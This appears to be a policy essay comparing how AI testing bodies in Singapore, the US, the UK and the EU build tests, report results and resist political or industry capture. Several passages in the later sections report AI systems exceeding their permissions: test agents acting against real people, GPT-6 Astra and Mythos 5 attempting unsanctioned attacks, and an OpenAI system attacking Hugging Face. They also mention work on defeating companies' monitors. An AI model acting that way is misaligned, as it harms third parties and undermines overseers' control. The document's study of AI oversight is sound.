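Critics can fairly object that a test without a pass mark lets a company gain a good reputation with little effort. With AI Verify, the company chooses which system to test, fills in the checklist itself and decides who sees the report. A written policy on talking to consumers doesn't prove that the staff follow it. The company can truthfully advertise that it used a government testing tool, and many customers will assume that it passed.

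Moonshot's grades don't solve this, because the company controls the test. Suppose a chatbot leaks confidential data in response to 10% of prompts designed to extract it. If the company sends only 20 prompts, the chance of no leaks is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If it runs the test six times with new prompts each time, it has a better than even chance of getting at least one clean result to show customers. With 200 prompts, a clean result would be almost impossible. A customer should therefore ask how many prompts the company used and how many times it ran the test, as well as the grade.

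Singapore defends the lack of a pass mark by saying that AI Verify was always meant only to let companies back up their claims, not to certify anything. That is a reasonable case for the tool's design, but it doesn't help a customer who sees only the advertisement.

Singapore's more practical answer to self-testing is a programme, announced in May 2026, to accredit outside testing firms. The Edge Singapore quoted Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, as saying that companies naturally ask "who can I trust as a tester?" IMDA named the first five accredited firms in October: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

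The AI Verify Foundation checks each firm's technical ability, track record, finances and capacity. Accreditation is free, and firms have to renew it after 12 months. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that the foundation accredits each firm only for particular kinds of testing. In its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, the foundation warns that accreditation doesn't guarantee that the systems a firm tests are safe, and that a test doesn't cover later changes to a system.

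An accredited tester makes it harder for a company to repeat a test quietly until the result looks good. But the company still chooses the tester, as in the security evaluations that Ross Anderson criticised. The foundation can drop lax testers at each annual renewal, though it is too early to tell whether it will. The objection is therefore strong against self-testing but weaker against the newer scheme, and requiring companies to publish bad results as well as good ones would weaken it further.

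### NIST keeps the questions

NIST has started a voluntary programme that gives developers much less control. In its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), developers submit models and NIST runs them on data it keeps secret, so developers can't train their models on the answers or choose the easiest questions. Other organisations can supply the data, and in return they learn how well leading models perform on their own problems.

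NIST plans to publish a leaderboard listing each model by name with its scores and their uncertainty (NIST, 2026). Developers get a free comparison with their competitors on the same data, which is valuable to a company that expects to do well. Companies that expect to do badly can choose not to take part, so the leaderboard may make the field as a whole look better than it is, even if every score is accurate.

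AITE also measures something different from Singapore's tools. Its initial tasks involve analysing images from quantum science, genomics and public safety, and test how well a model does this, not whether it is safe to use. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* warns against assuming a model will do as well on other tasks, and says a result is not an endorsement.

When NIST published its plan in July 2026, the programme had three tests and results from one model. NIST hopes to offer hundreds of tests eventually, but for now it will accept very few new tests and models while it works out how to handle them.

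## Does owning the test make an agency independent of its government?

An agency that owns its test still depends on politicians for its leaders, money and often permission to publish. The American AI testing centre kept testing models throughout 2026, partly with benchmarks its own staff had written. That year it lost two directors, the White House put other agencies in charge of classified testing, and officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of AI models.

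A government may want to interfere with a test, either to hide a bad result about a successful national company or to use a result against a company it dislikes. The American case raises both worries, though nobody has produced evidence that an official changed a finding.

### A centre without a law

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to NIST. No statute set out its duties, so he could rename it and give it a new mission without asking Congress.

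Some parts of that mission are in tension. The centre evaluates American models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, but NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* also gives it the job of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Its staff can do both honestly, but a bad finding about an American model would be awkward for a colleague arguing abroad that the model needs no further rules.

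In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new leader, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of that company. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over temporarily, according to a letter to Lutnick from Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China.

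CAISI had testing agreements with five developers by May. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed theirs with NIST under Biden, and Google, Microsoft and xAI signed that spring. The two older agreements gave NIST access to major models before and after release but didn't provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The administration didn't disclose the details of the newer agreements, *US to evaluate upcoming models* reported. The Commerce Department then removed the section of its website describing them, without giving a reason.

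Outsiders who haven't seen the terms can't tell whether a company could veto a report about its own model. That makes it harder to work out who is responsible when a report isn't published.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up a separate system for testing how well AI models can hack. The text of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to prepare it. The system has five steps:

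1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, in consultation with other agencies, build a classified benchmark of hacking ability.
2. They set a threshold. A model that reaches it counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting officials who include the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
4. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would be covered.
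5. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together.

As worded, the third step could mean that the NSA's director decides where the threshold lies, which models reach it, or both. The order doesn't publicly define the threshold, and it lets agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

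Only the last two steps are voluntary for developers. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, wrote in a post quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* that developers can decline the program but not the label.

An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days. Trump rejected it hours before he was due to sign, saying he didn't want to slow American companies down. His adviser David Sacks said the shorter 30-day period would let companies take part without delaying their releases. Thirty days is plenty for automated tests like UK AISI's, but could be tight for its most thorough work with human experts.

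The order rules out any compulsory licence or approval for new models, but the administration has other ways to stop a release. By early July it had imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. A company that has seen this happen to a competitor may not feel entirely free to decline.

The order doesn't mention CAISI. The commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, is only one of the officials the lead agencies must consult. CAISI already oversaw a group of agencies that tested models for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and some officials thought the order gave part of its work to others.

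CAISI also had little say in the decisions about Mythos and Fable, even though it owned a good test. Transformer reports that Fall received a briefing on what the model could do and that his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline, but that a contest between senior officials and business leaders settled the matter.

### The instruction to stop publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's account, which names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. CAISI was to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

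Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected on 30 June. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) reproduces his letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. Budd supported the NSA's role and acknowledged that foreign governments might steal American technology. But he wanted CAISI's research published "to the extent possible", because companies and researchers used it, for example to avoid unsafe Chinese models.

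*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to a White House official, agencies completed the classified system, a voluntary framework, on time. The White House has not published the text, so the public and developers outside the talks don't know what companies are being asked to do.

### What CAISI went on publishing

Several accounts since then have gone too far in saying that the centre stopped publishing. It released a full assessment of a Chinese model on 17 July, less than six weeks after the reported instruction, and two more by mid-September.

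| Chinese model | Model released | Assessment published | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, from Z.ai | 16 June | 17 July | General ability, hacking, resistance to hijacking, safeguards |
| Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI | 16 July | 23 July | Hacking, tested jointly with UK AISI |
| GLM-5.3, from Z.ai | 14 August | 17 September | Hacking |

CAISI (2026) gives the dates for the first, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) dates the last. All three are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

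The centre has also issued guidance that isn't about particular models. NIST's news page lists key practices for handling incidents during training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people do things they couldn't do before. The draft is open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

A separate report on an American model is missing. It's hard to say how much the June instruction contributed to this, because CAISI had published little of the kind before. The assessments of named models that NIST lists from between the centre's renaming in 2025 and June 2026 covered DeepSeek's models, which are also Chinese. The last joint pre-release test it lists dates from when the centre was still called the AI Safety Institute.

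CAISI's assessments of Chinese models do include American models for comparison. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports results from ExploitBench, a public test in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. GLM-5.2 reached 21% of the available milestones, while GPT-5.5 reached 41% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57%. CAISI therefore published evidence that American models were better at hacking than the Chinese model it was assessing. It ran the American models with some safeguards switched off to find out the most they could do.

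One subject did disappear from CAISI's published work. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration had told CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and, "as appropriate", publish the results. Khanna complained in August that CAISI no longer published anything about this, and the GLM-5.2 report has no section on censorship or propaganda. CAISI may have stopped testing for it, or may have tested and kept the results private. Khanna asked Lutnick whether CAISI would test future models for it.

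The pattern fits an administration that is happy to publicise the faults of Chinese models but cautious about publicising those of American ones. It could also have an innocent explanation. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so CAISI can test one without a company's permission or a confidentiality agreement. Either way, people who rely on these reports learn much more about the failings of Chinese models than of American ones, even if every number is correct.

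### A new name and an informal boss

In autumn 2026 the centre became CAISSI, after the federal government adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*). Some experts Terrill cites think the term describes an aspiration more than the technology. A testing centre that has to use the president's preferred term for what it tests is exposed to political influence, but the name change alone had no obvious effect on the tests.

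On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The sources were two former government officials who wanted to remain anonymous to protect current staff. The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

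The same story says that CAISI had "stopped publishing its research", which NIST's list contradicts. The story's account of the reporting line rests on different evidence, so that mistake doesn't discredit it, but two anonymous sources are weak evidence.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. Their argument is reasonable, because CAISI had little influence in June as a result of its distance from the White House.

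This arrangement is a problem because it's informal. When a minister uses a legal power to overrule an agency, there is usually a document that a legislature or court can ask for. A phone call suggesting that a report could wait until after a trade summit leaves no such document. The agency's staff may also guess what the White House wants and adjust their drafts before anybody calls.

### Should one body write the test, run it and decide?

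The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the executive order lets the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. No outsider with the right expertise checks either decision, so an error could go unnoticed.

CAISI's public figures show how much can depend on the threshold. Suppose the NSA used ExploitBench, which it might not, and set the threshold at 50%. Mythos Preview would be covered, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 would not. At 40%, GPT-5.5 would be covered too, but it scored 40.7% with a margin of error of 1.1 points, so it could easily fall below the threshold on a second run. OpenAI would then want to know how many times the NSA had run the test and who had chosen 40%.

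Public results let outsiders notice and question small discrepancies that they would miss if the benchmark were classified. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's report of 17 July but 24% in its joint report with UK AISI six days later. The second report doesn't explain the difference, which may come from a change in how the testers ran the model.

A secret test also gives a company no way to show that politics influenced the result. Earlier in 2026, the administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo. If the NSA then gave the label to one of Anthropic's models but not to a competitor's similar model, the decision could be sound, but Anthropic couldn't check it and even an honest NSA director would have difficulty proving it.

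As a remedy, the federation proposes that federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models, while agencies would still make the final decisions. These centres are nonprofit organisations that work for the government under long-term contracts. They have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing "trusted partners", because the order gives none and early access to a powerful model is worth a lot.

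Assessors from the centres the federation suggests would help catch technical mistakes. They would do less for political independence, because the Defense Department would choose them and already pays several of the centres. A laboratory that depends on the department for its income has a reason not to embarrass it. An assessor that could also report confidentially to Congress would be a stronger check.

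Combining the jobs isn't unusual or always wrong. The EPA writes limits for exhaust gases, runs a laboratory and decides whether a car may go on sale. The Federal Reserve designs the recession used in its stress test, builds the model and sets the bank's capital requirement. In both cases the results are public. A university could test Volkswagens against the EPA's limit, and Morgan Stanley could challenge its capital buffer, because they knew the figures. The executive order combines the jobs and also keeps the results secret, which removes the usual means of correcting mistakes.

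### The case for secrecy

There are good reasons to classify hacking and biological tests. A realistic hacking test may contain details of unfixed software flaws, and a biological test could amount to a set of instructions. Publishing the threshold would also let a developer aim for a score just below it. The officials behind the June instruction reportedly worried that criminals or hostile governments might use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

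The NSA also knows more about hacking than any civilian agency, but part of that knowledge comes from intelligence that it can't share, so an unclassified benchmark couldn't use it. Some readers will distrust the NSA's expertise because NIST adopted Dual_EC_DRBG, a suspect random number generator, on the NSA's advice.

These reasons support hiding the questions and perhaps the threshold, but they are weaker grounds for hiding every result, because results can show how dangerous a model is without revealing how to carry out an attack. For example, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to break into. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, while the best American models reached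 step 28.5 on average.

A published result can still help an attacker choose a tool. The joint report reveals that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop attacks. Publishing that does little extra harm, because anyone can download the model and a criminal could discover the weakness in an afternoon. Announcing a weakness in a closed model before the developer had fixed it would be riskier. Security researchers handle this by telling the company first and publishing later, and a testing agency could do the same.

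The agencies could also publish facts that reveal nothing about the test, such as how many models they have assessed, how many they have designated and how long each assessment took. Those figures would show whether the scheme was working at all.

### Britain's institute has influence but no legal powers

UK AISI has no more legal protection than its American counterpart. It began inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and developers give it access voluntarily. No act of Parliament guarantees its existence or its right to publish, so ministers could move it or close it as easily as Lutnick renamed CAISI. That began to look more likely in July 2026, when MINT Research's *Regulation and Governance* (2026) referred to the department's breakup and to a government idea for an "AI taskforce" to replace the expertise gathered there.

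In practice, the AI Security Institute has published more freely. It disclosed that agents in one of its own cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations, which was embarrassing for a body that tests other people's safety measures. It also compared GLM-5.2 with named American models and concluded that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. On narrow tasks, it rated GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.6, which CAISI had also chosen as GLM-5.2's closest match.

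That agreement offers some protection against political pressure because the two institutes answer to different governments. A politician in Washington who wanted a more flattering figure would have had to explain why the British institute's figure was different. The joint report on Kimi K3 offers less of this protection because the two institutes produced it together.

The British institute's influence comes partly from being close to politicians. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its director came from GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. Transformer points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published safety documents for several 2026 models credit the institute with finding multiple weaknesses and don't credit CAISI with any. So closeness to the government hasn't stopped the institute from doing good work, but its freedom depends on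 the current government's goodwill, which a future prime minister might not share.

### The EU's AI Office can insist

The European Union has gone further than either country by giving its tester legal powers. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, evaluate general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The Office may do so if a company's documents don't show whether the company is following the rules, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. It must first consult a board of national representatives. The Commission can then demand access to the model, including its source code.

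Under the Act's timetable, these powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce that risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Companies whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The powers have been in force for only four months, which is too short a time to judge how the Commission will use them against large American companies.

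The EU also handles its threshold differently. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and that number is public. Companies can argue that their model should be an exception, and the Commission must publish a list of the models it has designated. Computing power is a crude measure of danger and companies can plan around a public number, but a company whose model is designated knows the reason.

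| | CAISSI, US | UK AISI | AI Office, EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it sits | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Central government | European Commission |
| How it gets access to closed models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | By agreement or legal demand |
| Who does the testing | Its staff, with other agencies | Mostly its staff | Its staff, outside experts and contractors |
| Who acts on a bad result | The developer, unless another agency steps in | The developer | The Commission, which can order changes |

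The AI Office has the strongest powers of the three but contracts out much of its testing. In 2025 the Commission invited bids from contractors to help it evaluate risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. The Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation.

This arrangement happens to separate some of the jobs that the American order combines. One organisation can design and run a test while the Commission decides what to do about the result, and a company can ask the EU's highest court to review a fine. The separation is incomplete because the Commission chooses and pays the contractors. An office that can't do the tests itself may also struggle to judge whether the contractors' work is good.

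The Commission also faces political pressure. Its commissioners negotiate trade deals as well as enforcing the AI Act, and the AI Office's staff work for them. The Act lets the office look inside a model, but it doesn't require the Commission to publish the results of an evaluation. A commissioner who wanted to avoid a dispute with the US government could decline to open an evaluation, and outsiders might never know that staff had recommended one.

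### Which protections would have helped?

The events of 2026 give a rough way to compare possible safeguards, by asking which of them would have changed what happened to CAISI.

A legal duty to publish would probably have changed the most. CAISI's instructions on Chinese propaganda were to publish "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to whoever is in charge. The law could instead have required a published summary of every completed assessment within 90 days, with an exception for details that a named official certified as dangerous. Cairncross could still have withheld details, but an official would have had to sign for each exception, and Senator Budd could have asked to see the list. The duty would have to cover both American and foreign models, or the agency could comply by reporting only on the foreign ones.

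A fixed term would have made it harder to remove Burns as director after four days. Federal Reserve governors, by comparison, have terms of up to 14 years. When Michael Barr gave up his post as the Fed's head of supervision in 2025, he kept his seat on the board. He has since voted against the Fed's changes to its stress tests and, though he lost those votes, published his reasons. A CAISI director who disagreed with the June instruction had no comparable seat from which to object. Long terms also make it harder to remove an incompetent director.

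Outside review matters most for the classified benchmark, because the public can't check it. In the United States, the EPA's inspector general examined why the agency's laboratory had missed Volkswagen's cheating, and an advisory board criticised NIST's dependence on the NSA after the Dual_EC_DRBG controversy. Both reviews came after the damage was done. Reviewers of a secret test would need security clearances and regular access from the start, and they would need to report to someone other than the officials who run the test.

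A fixed budget gives an agency only partial protection from its government. The mortgage regulator OFHEO was certainly weaker because it had to ask Congress for money every year. But money played little part in what happened to CAISI in 2026, when the White House changed its leaders, role and publications without cutting its funds. With more money, CAISI could have hired more testers and found more weaknesses, but it might still not have been allowed to disclose them.

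All of these safeguards need a statute. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June 2026, would write CAISI's role into law and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Transformer expects the bill would make the centre harder to abolish and help it attract staff. The bill wouldn't force the White House to take the centre's results into account.

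## Does owning the test protect an agency from capture by industry?

An agency that owns its test doesn't have to rely on what the industry tells it. Owning the test protects much less against the influence of friendships, shared assumptions and job prospects, and may strengthen that influence, because the people who can build a good test often come from the industry. The British and American AI testers also need a company's permission to test its unreleased models.

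### Three explanations of capture

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). A rule can be worth millions to each of a few firms while costing each member of the public a few cents, so the firms lobby hard and few other people notice. Stigler thought industries often wanted regulation, for example to keep out competitors.

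Firms have just as much to gain from influencing an agency that builds its own test. They can lobby over the details of the test as well as the rule, and America's banks sued over the Fed's stress test. Free software does help in one way, because expensive tests favour large firms. An agency that gives its tool away makes it harder for those firms to use testing as a barrier against smaller ones.

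Wendy Wagner, a law professor, described a different problem in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010). American agencies must consider the comments they receive on a draft rule, and nothing stops a firm from sending thousands of pages of technical detail. Eventually only the industry's experts can follow the argument. In AI, agencies more often have too little information than too much, but they depend on industry in a similar way. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to the dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the advice they give.

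James Kwak's *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) tries to explain, without assuming bribery or deception, why American bank regulators were so lenient before 2008. It suggests that regulators adopt an industry's views when they see its people as members of their own group, look up to them, or know them socially. A regulator captured in this way can sincerely believe that lenient rules are good for the public, which makes the capture hard to detect and even harder to prove.

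### Why building a test can bring an agency closer to industry

An agency that builds its own test chooses what to measure, and if it also runs the test, it gets its own measurements. Building the test also makes the agency better at judging a firm's explanations, because its staff know how the test can go wrong. California's regulators, for example, could keep questioning Volkswagen's excuses because they were running their own tests.

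This is a strong argument for agency-built tests, at least against the dependence on firms' data that Wagner describes. But the agency then depends on the firms' former staff instead, because it has to hire people who understand the product well enough to test it. In a young field, most of these people have worked for the companies they will be testing, have friends there, or could double their salary by going back. They also bring the industry's ideas about which risks are serious.

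UK AISI announced in its February 2024 progress report that it had recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had worked at OpenAI. In the United States, Paul Christiano, the first head of AI safety at the institute that became CAISI, had also worked at OpenAI and had founded the research group that METR later split from. An agency that refused to hire people with such backgrounds would have trouble testing frontier models.

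Tools can also reflect their developers' assumptions. UK AISI uses Petri, which Anthropic built, in its tests for sabotage. Petri's code is public and it may well be the best tool for the job, but the institute is using an AI company's idea of how to look for bad behaviour.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) is one of the better studies of whether regulators go easy on an industry because they have worked in it or hope to. It used a rule under which state and federal supervisors take turns examining the same American banks. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did, although both were applying the same rules. The study found no support for the theory that state supervisors were lenient because they wanted jobs in banking. Differences in resources and in concern for the local economy explained more. This offers some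 reassurance that career ties don't make regulators lenient, but less that regulators don't come to share the industry's outlook, which would be difficult to see in data on job moves.

Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande asked 17 AI policy experts how industry influences American AI policy. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), they count how many of the experts brought up each channel:

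| Channel of influence | Experts who raised it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Controlling information | 9 |
| Status, one of Kwak's mechanisms | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

These are the opinions of a small group of experts, and the counts don't measure how much influence each channel has. Still, an agency-built test would help with the information problem and with part of the agenda-setting problem, since the agency decides which risks to test for. It would do nothing about lobbying or status. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government, which an agency also needs to write its own tests.

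### Who pays the tester

The best experiment on testers' incentives took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Factories there had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator for two years on a sample of 473 factories. About half carried on as before. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

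1. They assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. They sent a separate team to repeat some of the measurements, without warning the auditors.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

At factories still under the ordinary audit system, auditors reported that 7% broke the limit on particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors chose numbers that would let their customers pass.

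Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement wasn't due only to better auditors. The factories responded by cutting their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest effect that came mainly from the worst polluters.

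Duflo and colleagues changed all four things together, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of who paid the auditors. It also didn't compare private auditors with government ones. The auditors stayed private and used the same methods as before. The public side took over the choice of auditor, the payment and the repeat measurements.

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four researchers report an experiment in which the regulator's own inspectors visited randomly chosen factories more often. Compliance barely improved. The inspectors were already using their judgement to find the worst polluters, and most of the extra random visits went to other factories. So a regulator that does more of its own testing won't necessarily get better results than one that reforms private testing.

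### Boeing and the skill to check

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, has long let manufacturers' employees do some of the certification work on its behalf. It could never afford enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft. For decades the FAA appointed these employees individually, but in 2005 it introduced a system that let approved companies select them.

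Boeing's 737 MAX had a program called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor to detect when the nose was too high and then pushed it down. *The Seattle Times* reported in 2019 that Boeing's original safety analysis assumed the program could move part of the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees without updating the analysis it had given the FAA. Faulty sensor readings set off the program on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total.

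An international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, to assess it independently. The FAA had the legal power to refuse the certificate, but its engineers weren't following the design closely enough to know that they should. A House committee reported in 2020 that, in an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the responding employees who did certification work for the FAA perceived undue pressure.

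Delegation alone doesn't explain the crashes. Aviation became much safer during the decades in which the FAA delegated work. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and a larger FAA staff might have been deceived too. But the agency would have been harder to mislead if its own engineers had tested MCAS. After the crashes, the FAA did much more of the work itself, and for several years it issued the airworthiness certificate for each new MAX.

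This case supports building tests because engineers who build and run them stay familiar with the product. They gradually lose that familiarity if they only read a company's reports.

### What AI developers let governments see

UK AISI and CAISSI (CAISI until this autumn) have the opposite problem from the FAA. They have the skill to test a frontier model but can't make a developer hand one over. In April 2024 *Politico* reported that several companies had not given UK AISI pre-release access to their models, although they had appeared to promise it at a summit five months earlier.

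Access has improved a lot since then. The AISI blog lists voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI, an expanded agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. It also describes attempts to defeat the monitors that AI companies use internally, which involves deeper access than questioning a finished chatbot.

CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover testing before and after release, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. Developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the models can do. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified facilities. By the time of the agreements, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

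The public knows less about what the testers are allowed to say afterwards, because the government hasn't disclosed the terms. Part of what the public learns comes through the developer. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside testers, including the British and American institutes, early versions of its o3 model and the final release candidates. It reported their findings in its own safety document "where possible and relevant". A company that writes the summary can choose which findings to emphasise, even if the summary is accurate.

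An institute that needs access to the next model has a reason not to embarrass the company that supplies it. There is good evidence that UK AISI can resist this pressure. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In October it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorised attack. These publications don't rule out subtler effects, such as softer wording or a decision not to ask for something the company would refuse.

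Timing also limits what government testers can find. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late for some of the worst risks, because a company may use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. Tests of the final version could not have caught the attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted to be an embedded evaluator, but its argument about timing is sound.

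### Testing without seeing the model

Companies have a good reason to refuse access, since a tester might leak the model. Governments have a similar reason not to give companies their secret test questions. In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for this kind of problem. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the aim is to test AI systems even when the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential.

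OpenMined's main software, PySyft, lets researchers analyse private data without seeing or copying it (Collins, 2026, *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*). The researcher sends a program to the data's owner, who runs it where the data is kept, and only the result comes back. An AI test could protect both sides by running the model on the questions inside a sealed computer that neither the company nor the government can look into, so that the company never sees the questions and the government never gets the model.

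If this works, a company will find it harder to refuse a test by citing confidentiality. It could still refuse, since the agreement gives CAISI no power to require a test. The government would also need proof that the sealed computer held the same model the company sells. Otherwise, a company could submit a safer one, much as Volkswagen's cars ran in a cleaner mode in the laboratory. A tester who receives only a score also can't read the transcripts, which UK AISI relies on to find out why a model failed. Releasing some transcripts would make the method more useful but would protect the questions less.

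### Private assessors inside the companies

In autumn 2026 two AI companies gave private assessors access that is in some respects deeper than governments are known to have. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had "employee-like access" to the company. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

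METR's team at Anthropic has six members, who have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require METR to remove sensitive information from a report but can't veto the report, as Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The lack of a veto was a real change. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that under their earlier terms Anthropic could have blocked their review altogether, although it didn't remove anything from it.

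METR soon used the new terms to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. From August to October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and looked at internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

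Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help its competitors, which is plausible. METR had the right to disclose the removal and list the kinds of evidence affected, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

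METR also disagreed with its host in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A captured assessor could easily have found an excuse to omit the disagreement.

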